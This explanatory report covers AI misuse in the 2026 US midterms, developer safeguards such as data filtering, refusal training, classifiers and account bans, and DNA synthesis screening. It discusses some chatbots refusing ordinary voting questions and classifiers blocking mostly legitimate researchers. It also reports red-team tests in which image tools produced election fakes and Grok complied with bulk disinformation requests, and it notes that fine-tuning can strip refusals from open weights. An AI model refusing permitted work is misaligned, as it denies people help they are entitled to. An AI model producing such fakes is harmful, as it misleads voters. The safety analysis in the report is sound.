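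Learning that fakes circulated, or that analysts saw nothing unusual, should barely change anyone's estimate of whether fakes moved a race by a few tenths of a point, as long as the finding is nearly as likely either way. To use invented numbers, an observer might start by putting the chance that fakes had this effect at 20%. If analysts would see nothing unusual perhaps 95% of the time when fakes had this effect, and every time when they didn't, learning that analysts saw nothing lowers the estimate to about 19%. If fakes circulate in every election they influence and in 95% of those they don't, learning only that fakes circulated raises the original 20% to about 21%.

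Better evidence would come from deliberately varying who sees what, as in the chatbot experiments, or from measuring a more direct effect of the fake than the final vote. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a study of the second kind, in which Clemson University researchers tracked Storm-1516's invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. On this account, Russian operations now seldom try to change what people believe and mostly try to change what they talk about. If so, a campaign could achieve its aim without changing any votes, and a study of election results would not detect this.

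### Damage to trust

Experts interviewed by CNA thought the main harm from AI in the midterms may have been deeper division and lost trust. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Fortune that voters may be tempted to believe nothing rather than try to work out what is true. He also expects candidates to spend more time rebutting fakes and less time explaining their own plans, a harm that arises even if no voter believes the fakes.

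AI-generated content could plausibly reduce trust in elections, but the public evidence that it does is thin. In a Marist poll from March 2026, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. In the AAPC Foundation's survey, Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Neither poll measured whether trust in elections fell during the campaign. A fall would also be hard to attribute to AI alone, because news coverage of fakes and politicians' claims of fraud could reduce trust too. To study this, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after an election and record which fakes they had seen and which they had only heard about.

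*After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful online content, found that the midterm results raised tensions within political communities but didn't set off disruptive activity, which is rough evidence against the worst fears.

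## What can AI developers block, restrict and monitor?

AI developers have the most control over misuse while a model runs on their machines. They can keep hazardous material out of its training data, train it to refuse, check requests and answers, reserve some abilities for verified users, monitor accounts for abuse, and guard the weights. Determined users can sometimes get around each of these safeguards, so companies combine several. Biological safeguards are generally more developed than election ones. In 2026 tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about American elections, but every image, audio or video tool tested produced convincing fakes that supported them. Publishing a model's weights removes most of the safeguards, and keeping hazardous material out of the training data is the most durable of those that remain.

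### How a threshold triggers stronger safeguards

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to specific capabilities. Each developer describes in advance the abilities it would consider dangerous, such as giving novices substantial help with a known biological weapon. It tests new models for those abilities, often with safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. If a model has one of these abilities, the framework calls for stricter safeguards.

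Test results are often ambiguous, so much depends on how a company acts when it is unsure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes three companies' responses from 2025. Anthropic activated its Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its High rating as a precaution. Google DeepMind warned that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its threshold for help to novices within months.

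Measures taken as a precaution in 2025 are now routine for flagship models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5. It is harder to judge whether a model could help create new weapons. A threshold gives a company a reason to act before anyone is hurt. But the company also writes the threshold, interprets the tests and can revise both, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new weapons in August 2026.

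OpenAI has no comparable trigger for election manipulation. When it revised its framework in 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework's tracked capabilities and chose to handle the problem through usage rules and misuse investigations.

### Choosing what a model learns

A developer can remove documents about a hazardous subject before training so that the model learns less about it. Bengio and colleagues give virology papers as an example, which might make a model more helpful with potentially harmful biological tasks. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but they don't all filter for the same things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

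Developers of biological design tools have relied more on filtering training data than on other safeguards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two examples. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

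O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on language models by training several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or individual weights. Their filter worked in two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
2. A small AI model read the remaining documents and estimated whether each contained the unwanted knowledge. Those that scored above a set level were removed.

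The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and discarded every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training collection. The filtered models did poorly on a test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

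That result doesn't settle how much filtering would hinder biologists, because a vaccine researcher may need some of the knowledge that the filter removes. Bengio and colleagues also warn that filtering huge collections is expensive, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* identifies one source of error. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents also removes good material. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead, which are the short pieces of text that a model processes.

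Filtering has no obvious counterpart for election manipulation. A model that can write an ordinary news story can also write a false one, and a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at writing ordinary stories.

### Refusals and classifiers

After a model has acquired its general knowledge, developers teach it to refuse certain requests. They train it on examples of good responses, then reward it for answers that follow their rules. Beam's developers trained one copy of the model for general ability and another to follow safety principles, then had the final model learn from both.

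This training changes how a model responds to requests more than it changes the knowledge stored in it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares it to a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. SecureBio's comparison of refusals showed that developers also choose very different levels of strictness.

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests, answers or both. It estimates how likely the text is to concern a forbidden subject, and the service blocks any text that scores above a chosen cutoff. The developer can update the classifier without retraining the main model. OpenAI uses biological filters on GPT-6.2 Astra.

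Even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose that users ask 10 million biology questions in a month and would-be attackers ask 100 of them. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' questions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would produce:

100 × 0.95 = 95 correct blocks

9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000 mistaken blocks

Suppose that only about one in 500 questions blocked by an AI developer's filter comes from an attacker. The figure is invented, but when misuse is rare, most blocked questions would be legitimate. The mistaken blocks would fall mainly on virology students and vaccine researchers, whose questions look most like the forbidden ones. A higher cutoff for blocking would affect fewer of them but let more attackers through. Many mistaken blocks may be acceptable when the risk is a pandemic, provided that legitimate researchers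 have another way to get answers.

### The Brennan Center's election tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how well six chatbots handle election falsehoods. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) lists them as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Sonar. The testers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories on subjects such as rigged machines and mass voter fraud, using material from election deniers' social media accounts. Ahmed reports that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure.

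Their details were much less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error, according to Brennan Center researcher Lawrence Norden, interviewed in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

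ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test, supports the main finding. None of the six models affirmed misleading English-language claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them. The models did worse in Spanish, where four of the six failed to answer more than 40% of prompts accurately and completely.

Chatbots can more easily reject old conspiracy theories that journalists and officials have already rebutted than a new accusation like the one against James Talarico, which Gemini repeated. Norden expects most new election falsehoods to reuse familiar themes, and Hendrix's interview presents this as a reason for some hope. That seems plausible for claims about voting machines, but it wouldn't help with an invented scandal about a particular candidate.

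In tests of deceptive media, every tool produced some convincing fakes, including a scene of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the testers asked for help producing such material in bulk, most chatbots refused, but Grok complied, with a note that its rules didn't forbid election disinformation.

The testers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, sometimes about images they had made themselves, and some invented stories about the events pictured. A California law that took effect in August requires companies to put hidden labels in AI-made images, but most chatbots don't look for them (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). Norden singled out Gemini as the exception because it read the labels, did better as a result,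 and told users that a label was only one piece of evidence.

In October, the Brennan Center repeated its image requests with six generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*). That company appears to be OpenAI, since Ahmed reports that ChatGPT had begun consistently answering such requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled.

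These tests show what a motivated person could get from the tools, but not how many people tried or whether voters believed the results. The gap between text and images suggests that better safeguards are possible, because the same industry had already trained its chatbots to resist election falsehoods in conversation.

### Companies as judges of political speech

OpenAI doesn't allow political adverts on its platform. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* also forbids customers to use OpenAI's products to support or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure through campaign messaging at scale, including images and video. Campaigns may still use them for internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing.

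This rule depends on how much material a campaign makes and for what purpose, so OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether each political claim is true. But it also blocks honest campaigning. A small campaign might want AI because it can't afford many staff, while a richer one can hire people or run an open-weight model. Customers of a more permissive company face no such limit, so private companies are setting different rules for the same lawful political speech.

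ChatGPT's cartoons are a reasonable compromise because users can still make a political point or a joke, but the image is less likely to be mistaken for evidence of a crime.

Refusing to discuss elections at all is harder to defend. Bode and Groome report that some models refuse questions about voting, although the Princeton researcher Kevin Greene found that answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly accurate, at rates of 92% to 95%. An error rate of 5% to 8% is too high for someone relying on a chatbot to meet a deadline, but referring users to their local election office would address that better than refusing to answer.

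Voluntary rules can also disappear when political pressure fades. Norden says the website for AI companies' 2024 election pledges seems to be gone, and that he has seen no recent reporting on whether the companies are keeping them.

### Trusted access for scientists and election officials

Trusted access can reduce the harm that strict filters do to legitimate work. A scientist would prove their identity, show where they work and explain what they need. The company could then unblock particular abilities for that account while still logging its use. Safety researchers already get similar access when they test models without the usual biological filters.

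A developer could also train separate versions of a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that can produce one version with a hazardous ability, which the developer might offer only to trusted users, and another without it. Filtering the training data produces only the version without the ability, so a developer who wanted both would have to train twice.

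OpenAI offers the US Election Assistance Commission and state election authorities free special access to models for cyber defence, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems. But access may not be enough. The policy analyst Isabel Linzer, whose research Bode and Groome discuss, found a sizeable communication gap between AI companies and election officials, and even officials with access often lack the skills or time to use the tools.

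Verifying a person's identity does not establish what they will do. An insider could misuse an approved account, or somebody could steal it, so monitoring has to continue after approval. Strict checks would also favour scientists at large, well-known institutions over independent researchers and laboratories in poorer countries, so a fair scheme would need a way to appeal.

### Account monitoring and bans

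A message that looks harmless on its own may look suspicious alongside the account's history. Companies use automated systems to find suspicious accounts, and investigators can then examine the conversations, connect related accounts and ban them. In biology, this could reveal someone who keeps asking about dangerous subjects after being refused. Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, which it could know only by monitoring conversations.

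Public reports contain much more information about influence operations. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation that the company named "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to help write articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen small and medium outlets before OpenAI shut down the accounts. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI thought the work resembled that of a firm for hire but didn't attribute it to a particular group.

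OpenAI also banned a Russian operation that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who controlled it. The operation spread fake audio clips, one of which prompted a denial from Bolivia's government. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier ban, in August, on Russian accounts that promoted a different self-described expert group.

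On its six-point scale of impact, OpenAI rated the Iranian operation 4 and the Russian one 5. Most earlier operations had scored 1 or 2. The higher ratings mean that an operation got material into established news outlets or provoked fact-checks and denials. They don't measure changes in opinion, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether such campaigns change opinions.

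OpenAI worked out who controlled the Russian operation partly from internal reports that the operation's members had produced with ChatGPT, including discussions of pay, hiring and dismissals. A social media platform would normally see only the finished posts. This access is also a serious privacy problem, because a company that can read an operation's staffing plans can also read a journalist's notes, a campaign's strategy or a scientist's unpublished ideas. Limits on who may open a conversation, and for what reason, would reduce the problem, but a company that doesn't look at conversations will miss some abuse.

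Banning accounts doesn't remove articles that outlets have already published, and banned operators can return. OpenAI removed accounts linked to a likely Iranian operation in August 2024 and banned the operation again the next year, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024) reports that the first ban came soon after Microsoft published information about the operation. Detection can therefore depend on leads from outside the company.

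### Operations that nobody saw

A developer's report counts only the operations the developer detected. A company that finds ten may have caught half of 20 or 5% of 200. More cases in the next report could mean more abuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

Researchers who count wild animals have a way to estimate the ones they never see. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* cases, and *c* cases appear in both, then:

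*estimated total* = *a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Suppose one company found ten operations, another found eight, and four were the same. The estimated total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 operations, of which the companies had found 14. But AI companies share leads, as the Microsoft case shows, so their searches aren't independent. Sharing increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Some operations are also harder for everyone to find, which has the same effect.

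The operations that companies catch may not be typical either. A group that discusses its payroll with ChatGPT is easier to expose than a careful one, and a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't appear in OpenAI's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that the company is only one part of a larger system. The company's reports are good evidence that particular operations existed and of how they worked, but poor evidence of how common such operations are.

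### What remains when the weights are public

Every layer of protection that runs on a developer's servers depends on the weights staying there. Anthropic's Safety Level 3 therefore includes stronger security for the weights as well as limits on use. One of its measures restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, this can slow a theft enough for security staff to notice it. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second would take nearly 12 days.

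Such security matters more for a new biological ability than for election fakes, because anyone can already download models that can write political messages. The table shows what happens to each layer when a developer publishes the weights on purpose.

| Layer | What happens after publication |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Remains, and is harder to undo than other built-in safeguards |
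| Refusal training | Remains at first, but users can remove it with further training |
| Classifiers | Users can run the model without them |
| Trusted access | Ends, because anyone can download the model |
| Account monitoring and bans | End for people who run their own copy; a company that hosts the model can still monitor its customers |
| Protection of the weights | Ends |

O'Brien and colleagues provide the main evidence for the first row. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models further on text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives tested.

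That is a large relative improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the same share would be about $55,000 of computation. At that price, filtering could deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the share stays the same for much larger models. A study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters found that filtering suppressed unwanted knowledge more strongly in the bigger ones, but even those are tiny by current standards. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to biological design tools.

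Filtering has a further limit that better training data can't fix. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model without dangerous knowledge could still use such information if it was supplied from outside, for example through a search tool. They recommend combining filtering with other defences, but none of the combinations they tested withstood every attack.

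## How does screening of synthetic DNA orders work?

Even when an AI model's safeguards fail, a pathogen design is harmless until somebody makes the DNA or RNA it describes. Laboratories often buy this material from specialist companies. Synthesis screening means checking the orders and the customers before making the material. On 5 November 2026, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test whether the screening works. The policy doesn't bind private buyers. Fewer than a tenth of the known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

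### Why synthesis is a control point

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, whose order, or sequence, carries the genetic information. A customer sends a supplier a sequence as a computer file, and the supplier builds the matching chain. Synthesis matters for known pathogens as well as new ones because synthetic DNA can replace a live sample, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out.

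Suppliers can screen a DNA sequence regardless of whether it came from a chatbot, a biological design tool or a published paper. Screening therefore still applies to people who use open-weight models, but it doesn't cover every route to a dangerous pathogen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

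*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to 2002, when researchers built a virus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to agree on common safeguards. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice.

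### An order from a university laboratory

Suppose a university team working on a vaccine orders a gene from a virus. Suppliers differ in the details of how they screen such an order, but *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards and government guidance agree on the main checks.

1. Customer verification: the supplier confirms the buyer's identity, as it should for every order. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, suggest that even a supplier with few resources can check the team's institutional email address, affiliation and delivery address.
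2. Sequence check: software compares the order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches a "sequence of concern", the software flags it.
3. Human review: a member of staff finds out whether the team has a legitimate use for the flagged gene. This may involve asking about the project, checking a licence or contacting the university's biosafety officer.
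4. Decision and reporting: if the answers are satisfactory, the supplier makes the gene and ships it. Otherwise, it refuses the order and, where appropriate, reports it to the authorities.
5. Record keeping: the supplier stores the screening results and its exchanges with the customer. The new US policy requires it to keep them for at least eight years.

An order that raises no concerns can skip the third step. If an order looks suspicious, the supplier doesn't have to prove that the buyer means harm. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes the usual division of work, in which suppliers detect suspicious orders and governments investigate the people behind them.

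Order records are useful because screening can miss dangerous sequences. If dangerous material turns up later, investigators can use the records to look for whoever ordered it, and a buyer who knows this may decide not to place the order.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the user's laboratory, so no outside company receives an order to check. The 2024 US framework dealt with this by having manufacturers verify that buyers were legitimate. But a laboratory may keep a machine for years, and a check on the original buyer can't cover everything that later users make.

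The new policy adds a check on every job. According to NTI, a security organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, a DNA synthesis machine must not make a sequence unless a verified screener has authorised it. The machine can work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

This rule applies only to new machines. 王 reports that the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for older ones, and that Gronvall worries about the many machines already in use. The number of machines without built-in checks may therefore fall only as laboratories replace them. Joshua and colleagues, whose organisation funds work on DNA security, wrote the day after the policy came out that they knew of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

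### What the new US policy requires

The policy, NSTM-6, carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research, directly or through another grantee. When it takes full effect in October 2027, recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the Department of Health and Human Services will maintain the public list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

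To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers.

An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Compliance also affects federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety staff.

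ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an official summary, explains that the 2024 framework had already made research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. But the framework relied on trust, because a supplier could show compliance by posting a statement on its website or giving one to the customer and the funding agency, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

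| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that screening works | The supplier's own statement | NIST verification and mock attacks |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, with a planned cut to 50 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers, and screeners directly |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on buyers | Checks on buyers and on every job |
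| Records | Suppliers keep relevant information | Suppliers keep records for at least eight years |

Replacing the framework also caused delays. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start of the first stage, nine days before Trump ordered a revision or replacement. The second stage, with the 50-nucleotide check, was due on 13 October 2026. Some suppliers may now introduce that check about a year later than the government planned.

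The new timetable depends heavily on NIST, whose duties are subject to available funding. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but warns that the agency has a lot to do in a short time. A later administration could also revise the policy, because it isn't a law.

### Private buyers and the proposed laws

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, which puts it outside the new policy. A person planning an attack is unlikely to rely on a federal grant, so the 25% figure doesn't measure the remaining risk.

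Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes they will. Those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argued that voluntary screening gives a market advantage to companies that avoid the cost. The new policy reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Bipartisan bills in both chambers of Congress could close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen orders. It would also establish audits and adversarial tests, and require a review of the government's biosecurity powers.

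NTI sees strengths in both S. 3741 and the House bill, H.R. 10197, and wants their sponsors to combine them. It recommends that the combined bill cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. It also recommends that the bill require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. The existing bills may differ from these proposals. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

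Support for a general requirement is broad. In an open letter released on 3 June 2026, leaders in AI, biology and the synthesis industry asked Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names the main organisers as the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), two US policy organisations. The signatories listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of restrictions on AI models, also signed.

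The letter calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed", but its argument doesn't depend on proof that AI already helps attackers. It points out that scientists and governments recognised the need for screening decades ago. Some signatories have commercial reasons to support a law. The law would put the new duties on DNA suppliers, not AI companies, and suppliers that already screen would no longer compete with firms that save money by not screening. The range of signatures suggests a mandate is politically acceptable, but it isn't evidence that screening catches dangerous orders.

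### How well the checks work

Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which an invented organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from a dangerous virus. Of the 38 suppliers tested, 36 shipped material that should have raised concern, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). IGSC members share a screening protocol, but membership evidently didn't guarantee that a supplier would stop such an order. The result is a good reason to have NIST test suppliers instead of relying on their own statements.

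Customer checks are one weak point. Zakaria and colleagues find that even where guidance asks suppliers to judge whether a customer is legitimate, the criteria are often open to interpretation. Two suppliers could therefore receive the same answers from a customer and reach different decisions.

Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening tools missed some proteins that AI had redesigned, and that software updates improved detection. Major suppliers have updated their methods, but Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests in which performance still varied between tools. A missed sequence is a screening failure, but it doesn't prove that the redesigned protein would work.

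Screening therefore needs regular updates. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn that policies based on fixed lists of sequences could quickly become obsolete. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years, which would be much too slow if NIST waited for each review before changing its standards.

Developers of biological design tools could help with screening by marking the tools' output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that adds a watermark to AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier that found the mark would know where the design came from. But a missing mark wouldn't show that a design was safe or that a person had made it, because other tools might not add one.

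Joshua and colleagues strongly support screening but accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped. They think that, because of recent technical advances, checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are updated. Their organisation is funding better screening methods and a new programme on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract research companies and automated laboratories.

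### Cost and false alarms

Verifying that a customer is legitimate costs little per order. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order. At that rate, a supplier with 100,000 such orders a year would spend £95,000. A small supplier would pay for fewer checks, but it still needs someone who can interpret a flagged order.

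Free software reduces the cost of screening, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free and open-source tools. Mehta and Hopkins still see a risk that regulation will favour large companies, which can handle the work more easily. They recommend developing a competitive market in independent screening services so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

Many flagged orders will be harmless. Sometimes the software is wrong, for instance because a harmless organism shares a stretch of DNA with a dangerous relative. The 2024 framework exempted sequences identical to those in unregulated organisms to limit such errors, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In other cases, the software is right about the sequence but the customer has a good reason to order it, as the vaccine team does. Better software can't resolve those cases without information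 about the customer.

An invented example shows how quickly reviews can add up. Suppose that a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, the software flags 1% of them, and each review takes half an hour:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 500 hours

If a stricter setting flagged 4% of orders, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. The supplier would have to hire someone, make researchers wait longer or review each order less carefully. Since hurried reviews cost the supplier less and please most customers, regulators need to test the quality of reviewers' decisions as well as the accuracy of the software.

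### Uneven rules between countries

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have each taken a different approach from the United States.

| Place | Status | Who has to comply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026; full effect in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Loss of funding |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | No penalty comparable to the US loss of funding |
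| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states; fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
| New Zealand | Bill under consideration, but stalled | Private suppliers | Approval and oversight of suppliers; offences for breaking the rules |

The EU's proposal would go further than the US policy because it would apply regardless of who funds the buyer. It would also require benchtop machines to have built-in screening. New Zealand's bill would allow similar rules, but it is part of a wider reform of gene technology and has stalled over provisions on genetically modified organisms. The British guidance covers customers, sequences and benchtop machines, but none of its checks are compulsory.

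Elsewhere, the main legal constraint is often export control. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that suppliers in more than 50 countries need some screening to comply with export rules. But those rules punish suppliers for sending dangerous material abroad without a licence, so they don't cover domestic sales.

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, according to data that Zakaria and colleagues cite from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. The true number may be higher, because a company can screen without advertising it. The share of orders screened is probably higher than the share of suppliers that screen, since large companies are more likely to do it. Still, the share of suppliers with publicly identifiable screening is far below Joshua and colleagues' goal of having more than 80% of suppliers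 screen both orders and customers by 2030.

Much of the gap comes from a lack of rules rather than opposition to screening. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening, mainly because few governments had clear regulations on DNA synthesis. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and attest that they screen.

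American demand could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to meet US requirements to sell to them. They think a US requirement could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That estimate seems optimistic for the present policy, which covers only federally funded customers. A supplier could also screen its American orders more strictly than the rest.

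Zakaria and colleagues, two of whom work for organisations that provide free screening tools, favour a gradual approach for countries with no screening rules. Suppliers would start with basic sequence checks, simple customer verification and record-keeping, then adopt more advanced methods as they gained experience. If governments demanded the best available screening immediately, some suppliers in poorer countries might not take part. The gradual approach would leave gaps for years, but it would give investigators names and records they may not have now.

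## How would an engineered outbreak be detected and contained?

Screening DNA orders won't stop every attempt, so health agencies also have to prepare for an outbreak. An engineered outbreak would need much the same response as a natural one, whether or not AI had helped to design the pathogen. Doctors or laboratories have to notice it, officials have to slow it down, and companies have to make tests, drugs and vaccines. The main American warning systems look mostly for known pathogens, and new vaccines still take months to reach the people who need them. In the current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the first vaccine designed for the virus entered an efficacy trial almost 200 days after the emergency declaration.

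### The value of acting sooner

Suppose that 100 people have an invented disease and that infections double every four days. After *t* days, the number of infections is:

100 × 2^(*t* ÷ 4)

This gives 3,200 infections on day 20 and 102,400 on day 40. Acting 20 days sooner, or five doublings, means there are one thirty-second as many infections to contain. Health workers might be able to trace the contacts of 3,200 people, but probably not of 102,400.

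The example leaves out the delay between detection and decision. If a new warning system raises the alarm 20 days sooner but officials spend 12 extra days confirming it and deciding what to do, they gain only eight days. That is two doublings, so they face 1/4 as many infections as they would without the system, rather than 1/32. Such delays are likely because early alarms tend to be ambiguous. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls on President Trump to restore the White House's capacity for biodefence before the next crisis.

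The example also assumes that action stops the growth at once. If it only slows the growth, so that infections double every eight days, acting 20 days sooner leaves about one-sixth as many infections on any later date. Real growth is also less regular than this, because chance matters a great deal while few people are infected, and people change their behaviour once they hear about a disease.

### Clinics, wastewater and travellers

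Many outbreaks are first detected in clinics. US emergency departments send data on patients' symptoms to health agencies, whose software looks for unusual increases. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report for Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, finds that this system detected COVID-19 too late to give an early warning. The disease arrived during flu season, and the first patients seemed to have flu.

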